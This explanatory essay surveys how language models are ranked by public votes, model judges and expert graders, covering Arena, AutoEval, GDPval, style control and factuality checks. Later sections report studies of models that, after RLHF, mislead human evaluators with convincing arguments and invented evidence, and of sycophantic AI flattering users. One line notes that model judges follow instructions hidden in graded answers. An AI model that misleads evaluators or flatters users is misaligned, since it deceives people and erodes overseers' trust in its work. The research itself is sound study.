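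Hard questions can also make a model seem to favour its own answers. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong will often fail to recognise the right solution, so it may vote for its own wrong answer when it would have voted for the same mistake by any other model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this and found that only 51% of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

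One study, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), found no effect when it compared judges' scores for three models' answers to the same questions. It subtracted the human scores and the average lean of judges from other model families from each judge's scores. The remainder for the three families was between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce.

These studies use different baselines, which explains some of the conflict. Arena's compares judges with people, so it also counts cases where a model prefers the style it writes in. A model that writes and likes short answers will prefer its own more often than people do, even if it can't recognise them. Roytburg and colleagues try to exclude such causes. The distinction matters for understanding the models, but a preference based on either recognition or style distorts a leaderboard, because it gives the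 judge's own model wins that people would not have given it. Self-preference clearly varies between judges, and the simplest precaution is not to have a judge score answers from its own model family.

Using several judges from different companies can reduce the effect of any one judge's favouritism. Their verdicts still need checking against people's, because the judges may share a preference that people don't have. The three judges in *DSArena* came from different developers, yet all of them gave figures less weight than the users did.

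### Judging websites by using them

A model judge and a human voter sometimes disagree because they have looked at different things. People comparing two websites click on the buttons, but a model judge normally reads the code, which may look correct even if a menu is frozen.

Chi and colleagues, several of whom work at Arena, tested whether judges do better when they have a record of someone using the site. They took 6,858 pairs of websites from Code Arena, the platform's section for programming, where users had tried both sites and voted. A computer-use agent, a model that can operate a mouse and keyboard, then explored each site for up to 30 steps. The judge received the user's request, the code, and the agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning. These are the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge:

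| What the judge received | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and one screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code and a record of the site in use | 69.1% |

The gain is small and depends on the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna did no better with the record than with code alone. A much smaller model trained on 20,160 earlier votes reached about 70%. An agent that responded to what appeared on the screen was more useful than one that planned all its clicks in advance or one that clicked at random.

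Guessing would give 50% agreement, because the researchers removed ties. The upper limit is well below 100%, because voters disagree with one another. If 70% of people would prefer one of two sites, a judge that always picked that site would match a randomly chosen voter only 70% of the time. Some of the 31% of votes that the judge didn't match therefore reflect disagreement that no judge could predict. But the researchers kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes on the sites, and agreement with hastier voters could be lower.

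Automated judges in 2026 agree with people less often than GPT-4 did in 2023. The tasks are different, but the main reason is probably that the models being compared have improved along with the judges. The easy cases that raised agreement in MT-Bench have become rarer. Arena observes that its prompts are often complex and the competing models strong, so neither answer is better in every respect.

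### AutoEval, a judge trained on votes

Arena now uses a model judge on its own leaderboards. It introduced AutoEval on 30 July 2026 to score new models before enough people have voted on them (Arena, 2026). AutoEval can rank a new model in under an hour, while collecting votes takes days.

AutoEval uses a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Arena trained it on millions of votes to score the answers people preferred more highly. A general-purpose judge instead follows written instructions about what makes an answer good. According to Arena, the reward model predicts its voters' choices 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 and GPT-5 do as judges.

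To score a new model, Arena takes four steps:

1. It draws real prompts from recent battles, with an answer that another model gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new one.
4. Arena combines these probabilities with the human votes on other models and calculates the Arena score in the usual way.

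The conversion in the third step uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rewards of the two answers in place of the models' strengths. If the new answer gets 1.2 and the old one 0.7, the probability that people prefer the new answer is 62%, and the new model receives 0.62 of a win. Such fractions are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that people choose the new answer in about 62 of 100 such cases. An overconfident reward model that gave 80% instead would still favour the right model, but it would increase a lead of about 85 Arena points to about 241. Arena therefore accounts for ties and calibration when it trains the reward model. The human votes in the fourth step keep the new score on the same scale as the others. The leaderboard labels the score "AutoEval", and Arena updates it once enough people have voted.

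Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score models released afterwards. The rank correlation with the later human scores was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the human scores' confidence intervals. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. This is impressive because people prefer the better model in only 51.4% of battles when the gap is 10 points. AutoEval still couldn't reliably tell which of the two leading models of November 2026 was better, since they were only 7 points apart.

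AutoEval agrees with the human ranking much more closely than the general-purpose judges did in the study of reference models. It uses the same kind of prompts as the human ranking and was trained on the voters' own choices, so its errors are less likely to favour particular models. But it also learns the voters' mistakes. If people miss a factual error because the answer sounds confident, a reward model trained on their votes will tend to reward confidence too, and a high correlation with later votes cannot reveal the problem.

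AutoEval also still needs voters. Arena describes human preferences as a "moving target" and says that training has to include recent votes, because expectations change and the differences between models become subtler. Without new votes, a reward model would increasingly reflect outdated preferences.

### Where judges do better, and what people add

Judges seem to be better than ordinary users at checking methods. In one *DSArena* comparison, two reports analysed how long it took for an event to happen. The user chose the one with better charts. All three judges chose the other, and two of them explained that it correctly handled cases where the event had not happened by the end of the data. It also did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Those are sound reasons, and a hurried user could easily miss them.

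In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these, while the users chose it in 40.5%. But the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, which weakens this evidence. Independent statisticians would have to check the reports to establish how often the users were wrong.

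Automated judges of software are better at confirming that something works than at noticing that it doesn't. Chi and colleagues turned complaints from people who were building games with AI into requirements, such as that the player must be able to stand on a platform. Their best judge played the games and recognised 92.1% of the requirements that were met, but only 71.1% of those that weren't. A judge that read only the code recognised 63.0% of the unmet requirements. Both judges were given a list of what to check. Without a list, judges still struggled to find the faults that people had found without one.

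People also know what they need the answer for and how long they waited for it, while an automated judge that receives two finished reports has not waited for either. *DSArena*'s users usually preferred the more thorough analysis, as the judges did, but they chose the faster one in 37.4% of comparisons, compared with 31.1% for the judges. When users stopped an unfinished analysis after its rival was done, they did so within ten minutes four times out of five.

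An automated judge is the only realistic way for a developer with dozens of versions of a model to discard the bad ones. Arena recommends using AutoEval to choose the most promising models before paying for a full evaluation with live votes. The developer should first have people judge a few hundred of the same comparisons, then check how often the judge disagrees with them and which models those disagreements favor.

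## The case for expert judges

Checking a model judge against people helps only if those people can tell good work from bad. A reader who doesn't know tax law may not notice that one of two well-written letters relies on a repealed rule, but a tax adviser would. Supporters of expert comparison argue that only someone who could do a specialised task can judge how well a model has done it.

### Skilled outsiders with a search engine

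The best-known evidence for this view comes from GPQA, a graduate-level science test that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023 and that is now part of HELM Capabilities. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers, and tried to make them impossible to solve by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the results. Experts who had a doctorate in the subject, or were working towards one, answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% leaving out clear errors that they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could use any website.

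Random guessing would score 25%. Assuming people guessed at random when they didn't know an answer, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

Choosing the right answer from four plausible ones is much like judging model answers, so these results give reason to distrust public votes on hard scientific questions. An Arena visitor voting on a question outside their field has the same problem as the outsiders, and probably spends less time on it. The comparison isn't exact, because GPQA's options come without explanations, whereas a model's reasoning may help a careful reader find a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing. The widely used "Diamond" version of the test can't serve as further evidence of the gap between experts and outsiders, because its 198 questions were selected as ones that both expert checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong.

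Model judges can also miss what specialists see. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and GPT-4o marked their answers. Although it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave far higher marks than the human examining committee, especially for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument. A current model might do better than GPT-4o, which is old, but other weaknesses are harder to attribute to a model's age. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, notes that model judges are known to follow instructions hidden in the answers they grade, which a law professor is unlikely to do.

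### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to use professionals as judges. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. They include lawyers, nurses, software developers and industrial engineers, and workers in all 44 together earn about $3 trillion a year.

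The experts needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one applicant in ten was chosen to write tasks. Each expert turned a piece of their own work into a task with two parts: a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times and sent it back for changes. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks and based its results on those. The median public task takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100.

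Graders were experts in the same occupation. Each received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including the professional's, then ranked the work and wrote down why. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The method is expensive because a single comparison took over an hour on average. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

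Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the 2025 study, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The experts also gave written reasons, which make this figure more useful than a vote alone. Claude did best on layout and visual design, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. A firm that needs correct calculations and has someone to fix the formatting might therefore choose GPT-5, despite Claude's higher overall score.

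Experts care about presentation too. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting problems before submitting them, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Presentation is part of the job in a client report, so experts who reward it aren't necessarily biased.

The study also looked at how badly GPT-5 failed when it lost. A second group of experts most often called the losing work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

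GDPval leaves out a large part of professional work, because each task comes with a full brief and the model gets no chance to ask questions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length and left it to work out what was missing. A high score is evidence that a model does good work from a good brief, but many real requests are vaguer.

### GDPval results in 2026

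Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, lists the share of comparisons that each model won or tied:

| Model | GDPval wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

These figures count ties as successes, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, it would score 55%. The public leaderboard also reports wins alone, according to the research group Epoch AI, and that is the better measure of whether a model outperforms the professionals.

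At this level, comparison with a professional no longer separates the leading models well. Nearly every strong model beats a fixed human baseline, as it would a weak reference model in an automated benchmark. With one comparison on each of the 220 tasks, a score of 85% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way, which is wider than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested replacing the human work with work from increasingly strong models.

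GDPval was missing from the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version and gives each model an Elo score. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. A 9-point lead means an expected win rate of only 51%, so the top three are practically level. Converting a model's score into a win rate against professionals would require knowing where professionals fall on the same scale.

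### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a client would accept a model's work. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the job platform Upwork, in fields that include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project has a brief, input files and the work a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

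Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. A reasonable client would reject the AI's work, because it doesn't meet the brief as well as the freelancer's or is of much lower quality.
2. It meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the same standard and is better overall.

Three people evaluate each piece of work, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with the second or third verdict. Unlike GDPval's experts, these evaluators know which work is the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. This is one of the better arguments for human judges because it suggests professionals can recognise some faults more easily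 than they can list them in advance.

In October 2025, the best system, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were obvious, such as a video that ran eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for that model at high effort, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate in the 2025 study is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because so little of the work succeeded that they could agree just by rejecting nearly everything. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94% of the time. At an acceptance rate of 41%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so we can't infer much from the 2025 figure about how reliable the verdicts are now. When evaluators instead compared two AI systems' work and chose among three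 verdicts, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

These evaluators included trained workers as well as subject experts, and they took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether the work was acceptable. That was probably enough time when the usual faults were missing files and childlike drawings, but it may not be enough to catch subtle errors in an architect's plans. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less as AI work becomes more complex, and propose using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

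### Researchers voting on science

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies Arena's method to questions about scientific literature. A search system finds 30 extracts from papers for each user's question and gives the same extracts to two models. Each model writes an answer with citations, and the user votes. The team recruited 102 researchers for the first phase, all with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and then opened the site to the public. It reports 20,832 votes. The team's funders include the US defence research agency DARPA and Google, whose models are among those ranked.

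Researchers seem to check citations that other users take on trust. On Search Arena, a similar site for general questions, voters preferred answers with more citations whether or not the sources supported the text. On SciArena, researchers favoured answers with supporting citations and penalised answers by about as much when the citations were irrelevant or contradicted the claim. The model o4-mini classified the citations' relevance, so some labels may be wrong, and the two sites handle different kinds of questions. Still, this is good evidence for expert judges because it shows a specific mistake that specialists avoid.

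Expertise in one field doesn't qualify someone to judge answers in every other. Three of SciArena's creators checked 150 votes from the public phase and didn't know enough about the subject to assess 17 of them. They considered 9% of the other 133 votes wrong and 17% debatable.

Zhao and colleagues also had a second expert from a closely related field judge 400 comparisons. The two experts agreed 82% of the time. When researchers judged their own comparisons again at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Most disagreement between experts therefore comes from lasting differences of opinion rather than carelessness or a change of mood.

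Model judges did much worse. On 2,000 SciArena comparisons with a clear winner, the best of them, o3, matched the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time. Newer judges may well do better.

### Lawyers as judges

Legal experts have often preferred AI answers to those of other experts. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested four products on 200 questions about US law in July 2025. Law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then scored all the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

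The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. Part of the gap may come from the lawyers' shorter answers, which sometimes omitted points in the reference answer. The lawyers had fewer scores of zero. One question asked about remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers understood that it was about securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because some treated it as a real estate question or failed to find the right provisions. A judge without the lawyers' background could easily accept a fluent answer about the wrong area of law.

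Vals AI names no funder for the study but discloses that one or more of the participating companies are its customers. It also let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore leave out products that did badly, so they can't show how good legal AI products are in general.

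The second study has a design closer to Arena's. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 contract law professors to answer questions students might bring to office hours. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons between answers by their colleagues and by two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI's answer about 75% of the time. They also flagged 12.1% of the professors' answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI's.

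The study by Salinas and colleagues complicates the claim that judges must be able to do the work themselves. It found no significant link between how well professors' own answers did and how readily they recognised a colleague's strong answer. All 16 professors had taught the subject, so judging well may still have required knowledge of it, though apparently not the ability to write the best answers.

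Llama-4 Maverick, used as a judge, predicted the professors' majority verdict about as reliably as the professor who most often sided with the majority. The test was fairly easy, because a judge that always chose the AI's answer over the human's would have matched an individual professor about three quarters of the time. Still, the result shows that a model judge can sometimes reproduce lawyers' preferences.

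### How much agreement is possible?

Experts can disagree considerably when grading the same text. *SoK* cites a study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's marks was 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging three professors' marks would raise the reliability to about 0.81, according to a standard formula.

In GDPval, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues count it as half an agreement when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

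That grader was only 5 points below the experts' agreement with one another, which can look like the best that any judge could do. But a judge can agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that in every comparison a share p of experts prefers one answer and the rest prefer the other, with p above one half. Two experts chosen at random agree if both are in the majority or both are in the minority:

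agreement between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²

As with the website voters, the best possible judge always sides with the majority, so it matches a single expert with probability p. Since the experts agree with each other 70.8% of the time, p is about 0.82, and no judge can be expected to match an expert more often than that.

The limit is lower if some comparisons are clear and others are toss-ups. If experts were unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 58%, two of them would again agree about 71% of the time. The best judge would do no better, because nothing can predict an evenly split vote more than half the time. Every other pattern that gives 70.8% agreement puts the limit somewhere between 71% and 82%, and GDPval's half marks for ties don't change this. The same calculation gives the limits for the other expert comparisons:

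| Comparison | Two experts agree | Highest possible agreement with one expert |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 71% | 71–82% |
| SciArena | 82% | 82–90% |
| Contract law, policy questions | 77% | 77–87% |
| Contract law, hypothetical cases | 65% | 65–77% |

GDPval's automated grader was between 5 and 17 points short of the best possible result. It agreed with experts less often on strong OpenAI models, which may be a sign of self-preference, and it couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. SciArena's best model judge was at least 17 points short, so it had more room to improve at matching expert judgement.

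Some of the agreement in the contract law figures would occur even if the professors shared no view of individual answers. Two professors who each chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time, but otherwise independently, would agree in about 63% of comparisons. Salinas and colleagues compared the professors' agreement with this kind of baseline for each question and concluded that the professors share a professional standard. The averages clearly support that conclusion only for policy questions, which is surprising because one would expect more agreement on questions with a settled answer.

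A panel can reduce the effect of one expert's unusual views. If 82% of experts prefer the same answer, the majority of a panel of three will choose it about 91% of the time. If experts are evenly split, a larger panel won't help, and reporting the split would be more accurate than naming a winner. A panel can also be unanimous and wrong if its members all make the same mistake.

People who favour public votes, model judges or experts disagree about whether voters reward correct answers or merely pleasing ones, whether a model's overall rank predicts how well it will do a particular job, and whether that ranking is stable and fair to every developer. They also disagree about whether expert verdicts are worth what they cost, and whether experts can write down their standards well enough for a model to apply them.

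## Do voters reward correct answers or pleasing ones?

In August 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude seemed better to many users. One explanation was that voters liked long answers with many headings and lists. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tested this in *Does style matter?* (2024) and introduced a correction called style control.

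### How style control works

Style control adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + c₁ × length difference + c₂ × list difference + c₃ × heading difference + c₄ × bold-text difference

Each difference is relative to the total for the two answers:

difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Length is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the differences so that the coefficients can be compared. It estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together from the votes. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, far higher than those for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019).

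Suppose model A writes 600 tokens and model B writes 200, with the same formatting, and A wins 59% of their battles. That is a log-odds of 0.364, or a lead of 63 Arena points. The length difference is (600 − 200)/(600 + 200) = 0.5. Suppose this rescales to 1.5. With a length coefficient of 0.249, length accounts for 0.249 × 1.5 = 0.374 of the log-odds, or 65 points. That is slightly more than A's whole lead, so after adjusting for length, A is about 2 points behind B.

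The correction moved some real models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leader kept its place, so voters did not judge on style alone. Formatting has a larger effect when length is left out of the calculation, probably because answers with many lists tend to be long.

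In 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using a Google model to sort answers into five tones from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points. Cheerful models may also be better in other ways, so tone may not explain all of that lead. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of battles, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 fell when Arena controlled for tone and emoji as well as formatting. Meta had customised that version of Llama 4 for human preference, according to an Arena statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

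### Is good formatting an unfair advantage?

Voters can be right to reward formatting and length. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph when someone is assembling a cupboard, and a longer answer may include a warning that a shorter one leaves out. Arena agrees that formatting and prose are important parts of communicating with people.

Defenders of style control usually reply that readers can still value style. The method estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting, and readers can compare that ranking with the original. The original is more relevant to a company choosing a chat assistant for its staff, while the controlled ranking suits a developer whose software will strip out the formatting.

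Style control works well for bold text but less well for length. It estimates the effect of length mainly by comparing battles between the same two models in which the gap in length varied. If model A wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the formula attributes the extra wins to length. But A may have written more because it worked through the problem step by step, which also made it right more often. Style control can therefore take away credit that a model deserves. LMSYS acknowledges this possibility and says that its analysis is observational. A randomised trial that showed voters the same content in different styles would give a better estimate.

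Style control also doesn't correct for factual errors that voters miss. If voters overlook a false date in a short, plain answer, their votes still count in full. To measure how often people overlook errors, and whether the wording affects this, researchers need answers whose accuracy they have checked separately.

### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and uncertain in some answers, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowdworkers then looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

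| Wording | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers' error count was 57% of the researchers' for cautious answers but only 9% for assertive ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers knew what they were testing and their sample works out to only about 60 answers per style, compared with about 300 for the crowdworkers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong.

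In another experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and a different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though the first group had been able to find them. Errors that nobody noticed presumably lowered it even less.

The study used early models, and today's models make different mistakes. But it tested people's judgement more than the models' ability, and there is little reason to think a confident tone no longer sways people.

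### Training a model to win approval

Many developers use people's preferences for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the language model to write answers that score highly with a reward model like AutoEval's. If people prefer answers that are wrong but convincing, the language model may learn to make its mistakes harder to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned twice as much when they were right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators did not know whether they were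 judging a model from before or after RLHF. This is how often they approved wrong answers, on questions that both versions got wrong:

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

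The models hardly became more accurate. After RLHF, they supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators made an effort and used their full three minutes on the passages. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too much to read in that time, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument.

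Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so the language model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

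Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the experimental design.

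The criticism largely undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF had this effect. Training on Arena votes can make a model more accurate if it has the information it needs. But after the same training, a model that often couldn't know the answer persuaded the evaluators to approve 70% of its wrong choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. Arena users also ask questions that models can't answer, and they aren't paid extra for spotting bad arguments.

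### Flattery

A model can also please people by agreeing with them excessively, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI, randomly assigning each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic one. Those who got the sycophantic AI rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Fortune (2026) reports that people in the Stanford research rated the two kinds of answer as about equally objective, so they may not have recognised the flattery.

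Each of those people talked to only one AI, whereas Arena users compare two. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to the Arena's setup, because its 500 participants each talked to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one. When they chose which to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were especially likely to pick it as the one that understood them best, but no more likely to pick it than the other two as the one that gave the most useful advice. However, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people viewed an AI's excitement positively, but not its obsequiousness.

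Researchers had deliberately made the AIs in these experiments sycophantic, and the first experiment was about personal conflicts. Ordinary Arena votes show a weaker effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,759 Arena comparisons in which the user had made a claim. A model judge rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing. The more agreeable answer won in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable.

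Agreeing with a user is sometimes correct, so the researchers also looked for answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In 10.9% of comparisons, the winning answer made this mistake and the losing answer did not. The reverse was true in 8.8%. Voters more consistently voted against answers that wrongly contradicted the user. Only the losing answer did this in 6.3% of comparisons, and only the winning answer in 2.2%. On this evidence, most of the advantage of agreeable answers comes from cases where agreement is reasonable.

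Moral questions and disputes between people were an exception. When the user's claim about one of these was invalid, the more agreeable answer won more often, by 23.4 percentage points. The same difference was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, built to study diverse values. Preference for flattery therefore seems to depend on who is choosing, what they are asked to judge and what the conversation is about.

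The exact size of these effects depends on which model is the judge. Two other models matched the first one's verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether they were equal, in only 54% and 61% of cases. The overall preference for agreeable answers still appeared with all three. The researchers work at Meta, whose models compete on Arena.

### Checking the claims directly

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with a check on whether answers are true. Arena draws a random sample of battles and then follows these steps:

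1. Software breaks each answer into individual claims. It keeps only objective, unambiguous claims that someone could check on the web, such as the president's age but not whether he is doing a good job.
2. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a separate set of claims whose accuracy is already known.
3. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer.
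4. The answer with the higher average wins the factuality comparison, and a larger gap counts as a clearer win.

Arena had checked more than 2 million claims by the launch. About 1.3 million came from some 130,000 text battles, and more than 700,000 came from some 40,000 battles between models with access to web search. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. About 87% of the claims in text battles and 89% of those in search battles were true. The announcement gives no error rate for the checking system, which matters because small differences in accuracy can decide a comparison.

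An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. So if the score measured only factuality, a model could do well by making no checkable claims. Users would vote against such a model, which is one reason to keep their votes in the score.

The combined Bradley–Terry model looks for one set of strengths that fits both kinds of result. Apart from a small technical term, it minimises:

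total penalty = (1 − w) × penalty for votes + w × penalty for factuality

Both penalties work as in the ordinary fit. The factuality weight, w, can range from 0 to 1, and Arena uses 0.25. Suppose A gets 60% of the votes against B but averages 40% in their factuality comparisons. With equally complete data on both, the best fit gives A a win rate of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, which cuts A's rating lead from 70 points to 35.

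### Which models gained and lost

As Arena gave factuality more weight, scores rose or stayed level for OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models. They fell or stayed level for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models, and fell sharply for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1. Most open models also scored lower. Arena's text describes these score changes but doesn't list the changes in rank.

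Users' preference scores rose over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI steadily improved its factuality score as well. The Gemini 2.5 series was still Google's most factual, and Anthropic did not improve on the factuality of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, until Opus 4.8. A developer that judged its progress by votes alone could therefore have missed that its newer models were no more accurate.

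Arena reports a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores, but not how often voters chose the less accurate answer. This is good evidence that a high Arena score doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it doesn't show that voters are drawn to false answers. When most claims in both answers are true, a voter may sensibly prefer a full answer with one small error to a brief one with none.

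### Why 25%?

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains the weight as a compromise that should be high enough to keep inaccurate models from the top but low enough to respect users' preferences. Arena also describes its fact-checking as "very pedantic" and argues that most people would choose a very helpful answer that is 90% true over one that is completely true but contains very little.

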